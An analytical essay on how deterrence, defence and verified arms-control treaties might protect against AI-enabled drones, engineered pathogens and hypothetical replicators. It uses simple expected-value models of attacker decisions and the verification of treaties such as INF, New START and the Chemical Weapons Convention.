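# Deterrence and defence versus verification treaties for AI-enabled threats

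## The three threats and the two kinds of protection

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes some weapons cheaper to build or easier to use, and governments disagree about how to protect people from them. One school of thought holds that a country that fears an attack should rely on its own defences and the threat of retaliation. Another holds that it should rely on treaties that limit the weapons, with checks that the parties comply.

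The right kind of protection may differ from weapon to weapon. Armies already launch thousands of drones, some states could engineer pathogens as weapons, and self-replicating machines are still theoretical.

### Drones, pathogens and replicators

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Cheap drones have been deadly in the war between Russia and Ukraine even though most of the drones there are not autonomous in this sense. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reported that the two armies launch thousands of drones a day at each other and that pilots still fly most of them. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, attributed roughly 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties to drones.

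So far, AI has helped mostly in the last stretch of the flight. In the Ukrainian systems that Breaking Defense (2025) described, a person picks the target and software then flies the final 100 to 1,000 metres, where jamming often cuts a pilot's radio link. One or two such drones often did the work of eight or nine without the software. If the software adds little to a drone's price, each hit costs perhaps a quarter of what it did, or less.

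Claims of full autonomy need careful reading. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that AI in Ukraine improves particular functions, such as recognising and tracking targets, but does not yet run the whole attack. CSIS also noted that Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. Still, weapons are becoming more autonomous. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target itself, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a disputed report of a test that, if the report is accurate, went well beyond the AI-assisted targeting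 already used in Ukraine and raised the possibility that fully autonomous systems were entering combat. The journal argued that the report matters even if it is wrong, because armies may change their plans before anyone settles the facts. In September, the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be operating on one within a few years.

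Engineered pathogens are viruses, bacteria or other microbes whose genes someone has deliberately changed. The security worry is about changes that make them more dangerous. An attacker who releases a pathogen that spreads from person to person, unlike one who uses a drone, cannot be sure where the harm will stop. Some states can certainly run weapons programmes of this kind. The Soviet Union did so in secret for years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1970s treaty that bans such weapons.

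It is disputed whether AI puts the same ability within reach of weaker states or private groups. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, includes among its open technical questions how far AI will lower the resources needed for a biological, chemical or cyber attack. In *Synthetic Biology, Drones, and AI*, Heim, Lushenko and colleagues (2026) discuss whether it is already too late to stop criminals and hostile states from designing novel pathogens with AI. That discussion shows how worried some specialists are, but it doesn't settle how much AI would help them make such pathogens.

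A replicator is a machine that can build copies of itself from materials around it. No one has demonstrated a machine that can do this in the open environment. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how self-copying could work in principle, and in 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous with *Engines of Creation*, a book about molecular machines. The fear is that replicators could multiply very quickly. If their numbers doubled every day, one machine would become more than a billion in thirty days, provided that materials and energy held out, which is a large assumption.

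The reason to consider replicators is that AI might speed up the science behind them. Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment about submarine detection. If AI made research in that field ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress at the old pace by 2040, and a navy's new submarines would face sensors its planners had not expected. Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold figure and avoid forecasts. Their thought experiment shows that calling a technology "decades away" assumes the present speed of research, but it gives no reason to believe that replicators are possible or that AI is bringing them closer.

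### Deterrence, defence and arms control

Deterrence works by influencing the attacker's decision. It comes in two forms, which strategists first defined together in 1960, according to the Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025).

*Deterrence by punishment* means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The standard example is nuclear-armed submarines, which hide at sea so that they can strike back even after an enemy has destroyed everything on land. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, quoted by the Atlantic Council, says punishment often involves "threatening to destroy large portions of an opponent's civilian population and industry".

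*Deterrence by denial* means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it will fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car. A thief who sees a camera, an alarm and nothing worth taking on the seat moves on to an easier target.

*Defence* covers measures that reduce the harm of an attack once it comes, whether or not they also deter it. For example, a net over a supply road catches incoming drones. The net can also deter by denial, if the enemy sees it and decides an attack isn't worth trying. If the attacker is badly informed, reckless, or doesn't mind failing, the net doesn't deter the attack but still catches the drone.

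*Arms control* means agreed limits on developing, holding or using weapons. The New START treaty, for instance, capped the nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) trace the idea to the observation that war is not a zero-sum game. Two enemies can both benefit if each gives up something that makes war more likely or worse.

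Parties to an agreement of this kind may cheat, and two further terms, which people often confuse, describe the response. *Monitoring* means collecting information about what a party is doing, as when a satellite photographs a missile base. Governments no longer have a monopoly on it because private companies now sell satellite images, and this has real effects on arms control, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena*. *Verification* means judging from monitoring, declarations and inspections whether a party is keeping the agreement. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors monitored the missiles by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and verified compliance by concluding from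 the neutron count that a missile was the permitted type.

### Dual use and attribution

Two difficulties run through all three threats. One troubles treaties most, the other threats of retaliation.

A dual-use item has both peaceful and military uses, so possession alone does not show intent. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 components relevant to AI in Russian unmanned systems, including processors, memory chips and sensors. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and under 9 percent came from China. An inspector who found the same chips in a warehouse would learn almost nothing about what their owner meant to build. Biology has the same problem, because a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus to make a vaccine needs much of the same knowledge as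 a weapons programme.

The difficulty is worse with software. In *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, Poda (2026) wrote about a report by the AI company Anthropic that Russian operators are handing espionage and weapons work to AI agents. An editor's note above the article explains that the newsroom also uses AI, to transcribe interviews and translate maps of drone attacks, and that the same tools save hours for both journalists and Russian drone developers.

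Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. A government that threatens punishment has to know whom to punish, and the attacker has to expect to be identified. Early-warning satellites can detect a ballistic missile leaving its launch site, but a small drone made from shop-bought parts is much harder to trace, and an outbreak of disease may look natural for weeks. AI may help investigators. The National Defense University in Washington has drawn attention to 2020 work by Gerald Epstein and colleagues on the security benefits of tracing engineered DNA to its source, alongside a technical paper that used machine learning to do the tracing. Even a perfect tracing method could identify the laboratory that designed a microbe but not necessarily the person who released it.

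Defence does not depend on attribution at all. A vaccine works without anyone knowing who started the epidemic.

### Who the attacker is

Much of the disagreement between the two schools turns out to be about which attacker they have in mind.

A major power has cities, industry and armed forces that an enemy can threaten, and it usually wants to keep them. The threat of punishment can therefore deter it, though it can retaliate if punished. It can also sign treaties and accept inspections, or block a treaty altogether. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, decides by consensus. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept its 128 parties from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

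A small state also has territory and a government, so others can retaliate against it. It has little power to retaliate against a stronger neighbour, though cheap drones have increased that power somewhat. The Australian Army Research Centre observes that drones kill at no risk to the operator and at a cost that upsets the traditional economics of warfare. A small state can now use them to hurt a large one, but other small states and armed groups can also use them against it. Small states also have the most to gain from rules that restrain strong ones, which may be why no major military power was among the seven states that led the call for a binding CCW protocol (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama).

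Private groups, such as terrorists and criminal gangs, fit neither school well. They don't sign treaties, so an agreement affects them only indirectly, when the states that have signed it pass laws, police their laboratories and control what their companies sell. Retaliation is also difficult, because a group may have no territory and its members may be ready to die. Scholars who have tried to adapt deterrence to terrorism have looked for other ways to apply pressure, such as threatening the state that shelters a group. Denial and defence remain available, since terrorists can also see that an attack will probably fail.

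These categories overlap. A state that secretly arms a group and denies it can gain some of the group's immunity from punishment for as long as others cannot trace the group's attacks to it.

### The three positions

Those who put defence first point out that the weapons exist and that some enemies will use them whatever anyone signs. General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking US military officer, said in September 2026 that American forces must assume from now on that autonomous systems will hunt them (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). The argument is more immediate for Ukraine, and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* discusses how a country at war should weigh its survival against ethical limits on such weapons. Russia had already promised in the UN Charter not to invade its neighbours, so Ukrainians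 have some reason to doubt that another promise would help. The usual reply is the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe and lead them to arm, so that all of them spend more without becoming safer.

Supporters of treaties want rules before the weapons spread further. The best-known voice is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war. The ICRC states its position in the title of *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). In a speech published the following month (ICRC, 2026), its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.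 Much of this case is humanitarian. It concerns who decides to kill and whether civilians are safe from a machine's mistakes. Someone could accept all of it and still doubt that a treaty would prevent an attack. Alexander Schallenberg made the separate security case as Austria's foreign minister when he warned of an uncontrollable arms race, which no country can stop by arming faster.

States can oppose a treaty mandate without opposing limits. JURIST reported that at the CCW conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

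The third position combines the two, and its supporters appeal to nuclear history. In Fujimoto and Benz's account, the United States and the Soviet Union first deterred each other by threatening retaliation. Each then sought an advantage by putting more warheads on each missile and building better defences, which made the balance unstable. The treaties that followed left deterrence in place and limited what was undermining it. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences, because a country with a good enough shield might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. That precedent matters for anyone who wants both defences and treaties, because more of one sometimes means less of the other.

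Fujimoto and Benz do not think that the nuclear model carries over easily to AI. Governments built nuclear weapons in large plants over decades, whereas private companies lead in AI, which is digital and changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, but see a use meanwhile for confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without accepting limits. The timetable for drones supports their worry about speed. The CCW's experts are to draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and only then will governments decide whether it should be binding. If McAuliffe is right, fully autonomous drones could be fighting in large numbers by then.

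## How deterrence and defence stop an attack

Deterrence works on someone else's decision, so it helps to write the decision down. Suppose an attacker weighs what it expects to gain against what it expects to lose. It attacks if

pV − C − qrR > 0

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of mounting the attack, q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, r is the chance that the victim then retaliates, and R is the harm the retaliation does. All six are the attacker's own estimates. A country may have superb defences and every intention of hitting back, but neither will deter an enemy who doesn't know about them.

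Deterrence by punishment works through the last term. That term is the product of three factors, so even a very large R does not deter an attacker that is sure it will stay anonymous. Deterrence by denial works mostly through p, and sometimes through C, as when good air defences force an enemy to send ten drones where one would have been enough.

The example below uses invented numbers, with V at 100, C at 10, R at 150 and r at 0.8.

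| Attacker's situation | p | q | pV | C | qrR | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the victim to identify it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 80 | 10 | 108 | −38 | Holds back |
| Expects to stay hidden | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80 | 10 | 24 | +46 | Attacks |
| Expects to stay hidden, but faces strong defences | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 10 | 24 | −4 | Holds back |

The top two rows differ only in the attacker's confidence in its anonymity. The victim's arsenal and resolve are the same in both, yet deterrence fails once q drops below about 0.58. In the bottom row, the victim is still unlikely to learn who attacked it, but better defences make up for that. Denial can therefore replace attribution, which helps anyone facing weapons that are hard to trace.

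The replacement has limits, though, because the margin in the bottom row is thin. An attacker who put its chances of success at 0.35 instead of 0.3 would go ahead. If the attacker were certain of staying hidden, the defender would have to push p below 0.1. Even a modest ability to trace attacks therefore lowers the standard the defences have to meet.

A country can also lower V by making a successful attack achieve less. Cutting V from 100 to 40 in the middle row turns +46 into −2. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, takes roughly this approach. It describes denial and punishment as increasingly insufficient against these threats and proposes reducing an adversary's confidence that an attack will succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage. The report presents resilience as a new framework, but much of that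 framework is denial by a wider range of means, together with defence for cases where deterrence fails.

### Snyder on denial, Schelling on threats

The political scientist Alexander George wrote an earlier inequality of this kind, which Yamashita gives in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Under it, deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the chance that the other side responds and B is the benefit of attacking. George's version uses a single probability for both whether the attack succeeds and whether the other side retaliates, but an attack may succeed and still bring retaliation, or fail and bring none.

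Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in a Princeton monograph dated January 1959, though the Royal Australian Navy dates the distinction to 1960. He developed it in his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*. He also distinguished deterrence from defence, because a country can have one without the other. Torsvoll (2017), in a review of the book, explains that a country may be able to stop an invasion but unable to hurt the invader at home, or the reverse.

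Snyder also saw that punishment threatens more harm than denial but is much less likely to happen. The victim may well hesitate to punish an attacker who can strike back, while forces placed to resist an attack will normally resist it. An attacker can also calculate the losses from denial more easily than those from punishment. This difference became urgent in the Cold War once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, because Europeans began to doubt that the United States would start a nuclear war on their behalf. In the terms of the inequality, R was enormous but r was falling.

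The economist Thomas Schelling concentrated on r. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), he observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but the French had reason to doubt they would defend France. A threat to fight for one's own territory is credible by itself. Other threats have to be made credible, and one way to do that is to give up the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and an enemy who sees the bridge burn knows this. Snyder thought American troops on the European border made the American threat more credible in this way, because an invader would have had to fight them and so bring the United States into the war. Forces that serve denial can therefore raise r as well as lower p.

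Threats also need assurances. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. The inequality leaves this out by setting the attacker's loss from holding back at zero. Suppose the attacker in the top row of the table comes to think there is an even chance that its rival will attack anyway and do harm worth 100, and that striking first would prevent this. Holding back is now worth −50 and attacking −38, so attacking is the better choice. Schelling concluded that an enemy who expects to be attacked whatever it does has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

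AI can strengthen the threat of retaliation while weakening the assurance of restraint. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomous weapons may make retaliation more credible, as long as the enemy knows about them. But a government's promise to hold fire becomes hard to believe if it hands the decision to fire to software, or if its enemy suspects that it has. Speed has a similar effect, because retaliation within seconds is frightening but leaves no time to call it off.

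Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which aims to prevent an action, from what he called *compellence*, which aims to make someone act. Compellence is harder because the side making the threat usually has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how much it wants. Stopping something an opponent is already doing, such as harassment or a blockade, is partly compellence. A country under daily drone attack is in this position because it can no longer wait for the enemy to decide whether to attack.

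### What happens when both sides spend more

Whether a defender can afford denial depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how expensive and difficult attacking is compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this idea central to the study of war in a 1978 article. He argued that when attacking is easier, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. He added that much depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

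Most later writers treated the balance as a fixed ratio for a given period and its technology. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, it should need $6 million to overcome $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. A wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but protects far more than twice as well, because an enemy can walk round the shorter wall. The paper's historical example is France's Maginot Line, which didn't cover the Belgian frontier. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap.

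Their clearest model concerns software flaws. An attacker wants *zero days*, flaws that the defender hasn't found. If a system has N flaws and each side finds them at random, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

zero days, where A and D are the numbers that attacker and defender find, neither greater than N. Take ten flaws and equal effort. When each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. When each finds five, it can expect 2.5. When each finds nine, the figure is down to 0.9, and at ten it is zero. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front and large ones fill it.

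The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, then on average one missile gets through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and a hundred get through when a thousand face a thousand. A ship can't solve this by launching many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better. They can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might block every approach to a target through the air. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this "plausible but far from certain", and their argument matters less if guns stop more drones than other drones do. They left pathogens for later work.

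Under this model, defenders have some hope in the long run but face a bad period first. AI and robotics make it cheap to add more copies of a weapon, which could get both sides through that period quickly. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the long-run improvement assumes that defenders invest, and that an attacker who spends something will have the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

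*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), another model of cyber conflict, is less encouraging even about defenders who do invest. In it, attackers use AI partly to erode the defender's AI. The defender may start with the advantage, because with no defensive AI there is nothing to erode, but each further investment gives the attacker more to erode, so the advantage can shrink or reverse. Defence can still be worthwhile, because the result concerns the next unit of spending on each side, not the total harm. But the late turn in the defender's favour happens only in certain kinds of conflict, and nobody should assume it for a new one.

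A defender may not need to close every gap, because attackers give up once an attack is no longer worth the cost. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who commits to a level of protection and an attacker who then decides how hard to try. When the cost of attacking was low (0.25 in the model's units), the attacker got in 58 percent of the time even against the best defence the defender could afford. When the cost rose to 0.6, it was worth protecting the system well enough that the attacker didn't try. This took 2.58 units of spending if the defender could fund faster repairs as well as finding flaws, and 3.40 if it could only fund finding flaws. As the cost of attacking rose further, deterrence required less spending on finding flaws. The worry is that AI will lower the cost of attacking, in which case a level of defence that used to deter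 attackers may no longer deter them, even if it works as well as before.

### Where the model breaks

The inequality describes an attacker who weighs losses and wants to avoid them, which not all attackers do. Trager's *Deterring Terrorism*, written when George W. Bush was president, sets out the usual argument that deterrence is useless against terrorists, which starts from the claim that they are irrational. Irrational may be the wrong word, since a group can want terrible things and still plan carefully to get them. If a group wants destruction for its own sake and has nothing it minds losing, the retaliation term drops out and the group attacks if pV is greater than C. With the numbers above, defences would have to keep its chance of success under one in ten, or under one in a hundred if it valued success at 1,000 instead of 100. Some groups hope to provoke retaliation, so a higher q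 makes an attack more attractive to them.

Misperception is a more ordinary problem. An attacker who wrongly puts p at 0.8 will attack even when the defences would beat it. HCSS's *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021) says that no deterrent can be foolproof and attributes many failures to such mistakes. As Lonergan notes, better intelligence from AI could make them rarer if the software is reliable. But AI also makes strength harder to display. A government can parade a missile but not software, and demonstrating how well the software works may teach an enemy how to beat it.

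When a state attacks through a proxy, q is the product of two probabilities. If the victim has a 90 percent chance of identifying the group that attacked but only a 30 percent chance of proving who sent it, the sponsor faces a q of 0.27. With the other values from the top row, the sponsor's total is then about +38 instead of −38. Pressing the state behind a group, which scholars call *triadic deterrence*, therefore works only when the victim can show which state that is. The research firm NSI (2024) reviews this model and others, including *delegitimisation*, which undermines the justifications a group gives for violence.

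Accidents involve no decision to attack, so there is nothing to deter. For example, a drone may misidentify its target, or a microbe may escape from a laboratory. The threat of punishment might make governments more careful, but it can also turn an accident into a war if the victim mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates. Commitments like Schelling's burned bridges add to this danger, because they make a threat believable but also make retaliation hard to stop.

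The calculation needs an extra term for attacks that may spread back to the attacker. If an attacker in the middle row of the table thought there was an even chance that a contagious weapon would come back and do it harm worth 100, the expected loss of 50 would turn +46 into −4. Unlike retaliation, this danger doesn't depend on anyone tracing the attack. It may be one reason a government would hesitate to release a contagious disease. It does little to deter a group that doesn't care what happens to its own side, or a state that thinks, rightly or wrongly, that it can protect its own people.

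### Keeping the capacity under a treaty

A country may have reason to keep paying for defences against a weapon that a treaty bans, partly because they serve as insurance. Snyder's rule for defence planning, as Torsvoll reports it, was to minimise the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, plus the cost of being prepared. As an illustration, suppose a treaty cuts the yearly chance of an attack to 2 percent, an attack would do damage worth 1,000 to an unprepared country and 400 to a prepared one, and preparation costs 5 a year. The unprepared country expects to lose 20 a year. The prepared country expects to lose 8 and spends 5, for a total of 13, so it should keep its defences even with the treaty in place.

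Strong defences also reduce the temptation to cheat, because a hidden weapon is most useful when everybody else has lowered their defences. They move a would-be cheat from the middle row of the table to the bottom one, where the attack it is secretly preparing is no longer worthwhile. They may even force it to build a larger arsenal before the attack looks worthwhile, which takes longer and gives inspectors more to find.

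A sceptic can answer that preparation is worth less if the treaty makes an attack less likely. If the yearly chance of an attack falls to half a percent, the unprepared country expects to lose 5 and the prepared one pays 7 in all. On these figures, preparation is worthwhile only if the chance is above roughly 0.8 percent. This is a fair point about how much to spend, but the chance of attack may be low partly because the defences exist, and dropping them could raise it.

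A country that keeps a stock of a banned weapon for retaliation is breaking the treaty, and its neighbours can't know that it only means to retaliate. But countries can still deter attacks under the treaty, because retaliation needn't use the same weapon as the attack. A country can give up biological weapons and still threaten an attacker with ordinary bombs.

### The arms-race objection

Those bombs raise the main objection to relying on one's own strength, the security dilemma. A force that can retaliate can usually also attack first, so a neighbour may arm in response. The inequality also quantifies the worry behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, that even purely defensive systems can be a threat. If a country in the top row of the table built defences that cut the harm from retaliation from 150 to 30, its total would rise from −38 to about +48.

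Governments can reply by choosing capacities that are of little use in an attack, such as nets and shelters. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes a dispute between two schools of international relations over whether this reassures anyone. Defensive realists think that a state's choice of forces can reveal its intentions. Offensive realists think it cannot, because an aggressor has every reason to look peaceful. They have a point about intentions, but a shelter limits what its owner can do to others, whatever the owner wants, at least if no attacking force stands ready behind it.

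AI makes the choice harder because the research that produces a defence may also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building AI to defend against AI-enabled threats can also speed up offence, and cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity. A country can put up a net against drones without helping anyone build a better drone, but it is much less clear that it can train an AI system to find weaknesses in its own defences without creating a tool for finding them in other people's.

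A shift towards defence may not always help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the usual view that states become steadily worse off as attacking gets easier. In its model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to keep the peace. They do worse when offence has a large advantage, because war is likely, although the wars tend to be short and small. They do worst in between, where they need large arsenals to deter attacks and fight large wars when deterrence fails. If that is right, a country that improves its defences when attacking is easy could, for a while, leave both itself and its rival worse off.

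## How treaties are verified and why states refuse verification

Arms control could end that race, but each rival needs to know that the other has stopped building the weapon. The surest way for a state to show this is to admit foreign inspectors, which few governments like to do.

### From a definition to a response

Verification starts with the treaty's wording, which has to be precise enough for an inspector to recognise a violation. The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so once both countries had destroyed theirs, even one such missile was a violation. New START instead limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Chemical weapons are harder to define because many poisons have ordinary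 uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans toxic chemicals by purpose. For example, it allows a town to keep chlorine for cleaning water but prohibits an army from putting it in shells.

The parties then declare what they have and where they keep it. Under New START, they exchanged this data twice a year (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). A declaration may be false, but it commits the state to specific claims. A missile found at a base where the state declared none shows that the declaration was wrong, without anyone having to prove what the missile was for.

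Each side also watches from outside with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which diplomats call *national technical means*. The two superpowers checked some treaties this way alone, and others by comparing declarations with satellite pictures and inspections, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). A treaty can also protect this kind of spying. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 33 treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with such methods and seven against hiding weapons from them, all in treaties between two parties.

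Satellites can count missile silos, but they easily lose track of small missiles moved by truck at night, so the INF Treaty also needed inspectors. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked departing trucks for SS-20 missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) records that the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, though satellite monitoring continued.

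New START's inspectors could require the host, at short notice, to let them count a missile's re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry its warheads. No earlier treaty had provided for counting them directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The two sides made eighteen visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has far too many members for each to inspect all the others, so about 100 inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspect on behalf of them all. They have watched members destroy their declared stocks, and on routine visits to civilian plants they check the declared chemicals and activities against the plants' records and equipment. Who inspects seems to depend heavily on the number of parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party treaties use the parties' own inspectors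 95 percent of the time, while treaties with many parties use an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time.

An odd reading or a locked door may have an innocent explanation, so treaties usually give the parties a forum for raising questions. New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, called "an all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand a *challenge inspection* of a site they suspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected state.

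Doubts about compliance are hard to settle once inspectors lose access. Vladimir Putin halted New START inspections in 2023, and Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspectors with the right to look inside the missiles could have helped determine whether it did.

Finally, inspectors have no power to punish violations, so someone else has to respond. The injured party can impose sanctions, rearm, attack or leave the treaty. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty and in December 2018 gave it 60 days to comply. The treaty collapsed the following year. Some analysts thought the violation was too small to justify a response that freed both sides from the treaty's limits.

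### The chance of catching a cheat, and the time left to act

A useful regime has to pass two tests, and a treaty can pass one while failing the other.

The chance of detecting a violation depends on how many sites inspectors visit and whether they recognise a violation when they see one. Suppose a country declares 200 sites, two of which are secretly used to break the treaty, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance that they miss both is (180/200) × (179/199), or about 81 percent, so the chance that they visit at least one is about 19 percent. They would need to visit 59 sites for an even chance and 137 for a 90 percent chance. If inspectors recognise a violation at only four out of five of the violating sites they visit, 20 visits give them about a 15 percent chance of detecting one.

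Large programmes are easier to catch. If a state were cheating at ten of the 200 sites, inspectors visiting 20 at random would have about a 66 percent chance of reaching at least one of the ten. Even if it were cheating at only two, inspectors who drew a new random sample of 20 each year would have about a 65 percent chance of visiting at least one of them over five years.

All these figures apply only if the sites violating the treaty have been declared. Inspectors who sample from declared sites will never find an undeclared one, however many they visit. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and the secret came out only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Random inspection can't replace satellites, spies and defectors, which may reveal where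 to look.

The other test is timeliness. Detection, decision and response together must take less than the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to build a usable weapon. Suppose the breakout time is twelve months, and a rival needs four months to detect the violation, three to decide what to do and four to respond. The rival has a month to spare. If AI cut the breakout time to eight months, the same inspectors would find just as many violations, but the response would come three months too late for the treaty to protect anybody. Likewise, the 65 percent chance of detection over five years offers little protection against a weapon that takes one year to build.

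Battleships were easy to monitor because they were enormous, they took years to build and shipyards built them in the open. In the 1920s and early 1930s the great powers limited them by treaty without any inspections, because they trusted their spies and the newspapers to notice a new one. Small violations of the tonnage limits could escape notice, but the British Admiralty thought these hardly mattered.

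### Coe and Vaynman on the cost of openness

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete. It doesn't explain why governments refuse inspections. A government that wants to prove it isn't arming can let its rival look wherever it likes, and inspectors cost very little compared with armies.

In their model, one country may arm and its rival may respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. During each period the first country can pay a cost k to try for a new weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the rival notices it with probability τ. When the rival can watch only from outside, a deal is possible if

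δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, which is also the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the first country would be with the weapon than if its rival caught and punished it, and δ is the weight the first country gives to the next period relative to this one. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the reward the country can expect to lose by cheating, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because the rival notices the attempt.

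With the invented values S = 2, G = 6, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, if each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the rival needs at least a 43 percent chance of noticing it. If better technology raises the chance of success to 30 percent, the rival needs at least a 78 percent chance. Anything that helps a violator work faster therefore makes a treaty harder to verify, even if it doesn't hide the work.

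When satellites and spies can't provide a high enough chance of detecting violations, the monitored country has to admit inspectors. The inspectors may also learn where a base is weak or how few shells are in a depot, and their government may decide that it would do better to attack or out-build its rival than to keep the agreement. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that it endangers the monitored country. If one side needs a 78 percent chance of detection and the other is safe only up to 60 percent, they can't make a deal that would benefit them both. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and think it is severe often enough to explain why arms control agreements are so rare.

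The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat, because a rival with perfect monitoring would see the cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This is a good reply to people who say that enemies always cheat, but it depends on the rival being as ready to respond as it was before the treaty. A country that had let its defences weaken after signing would be worse off.

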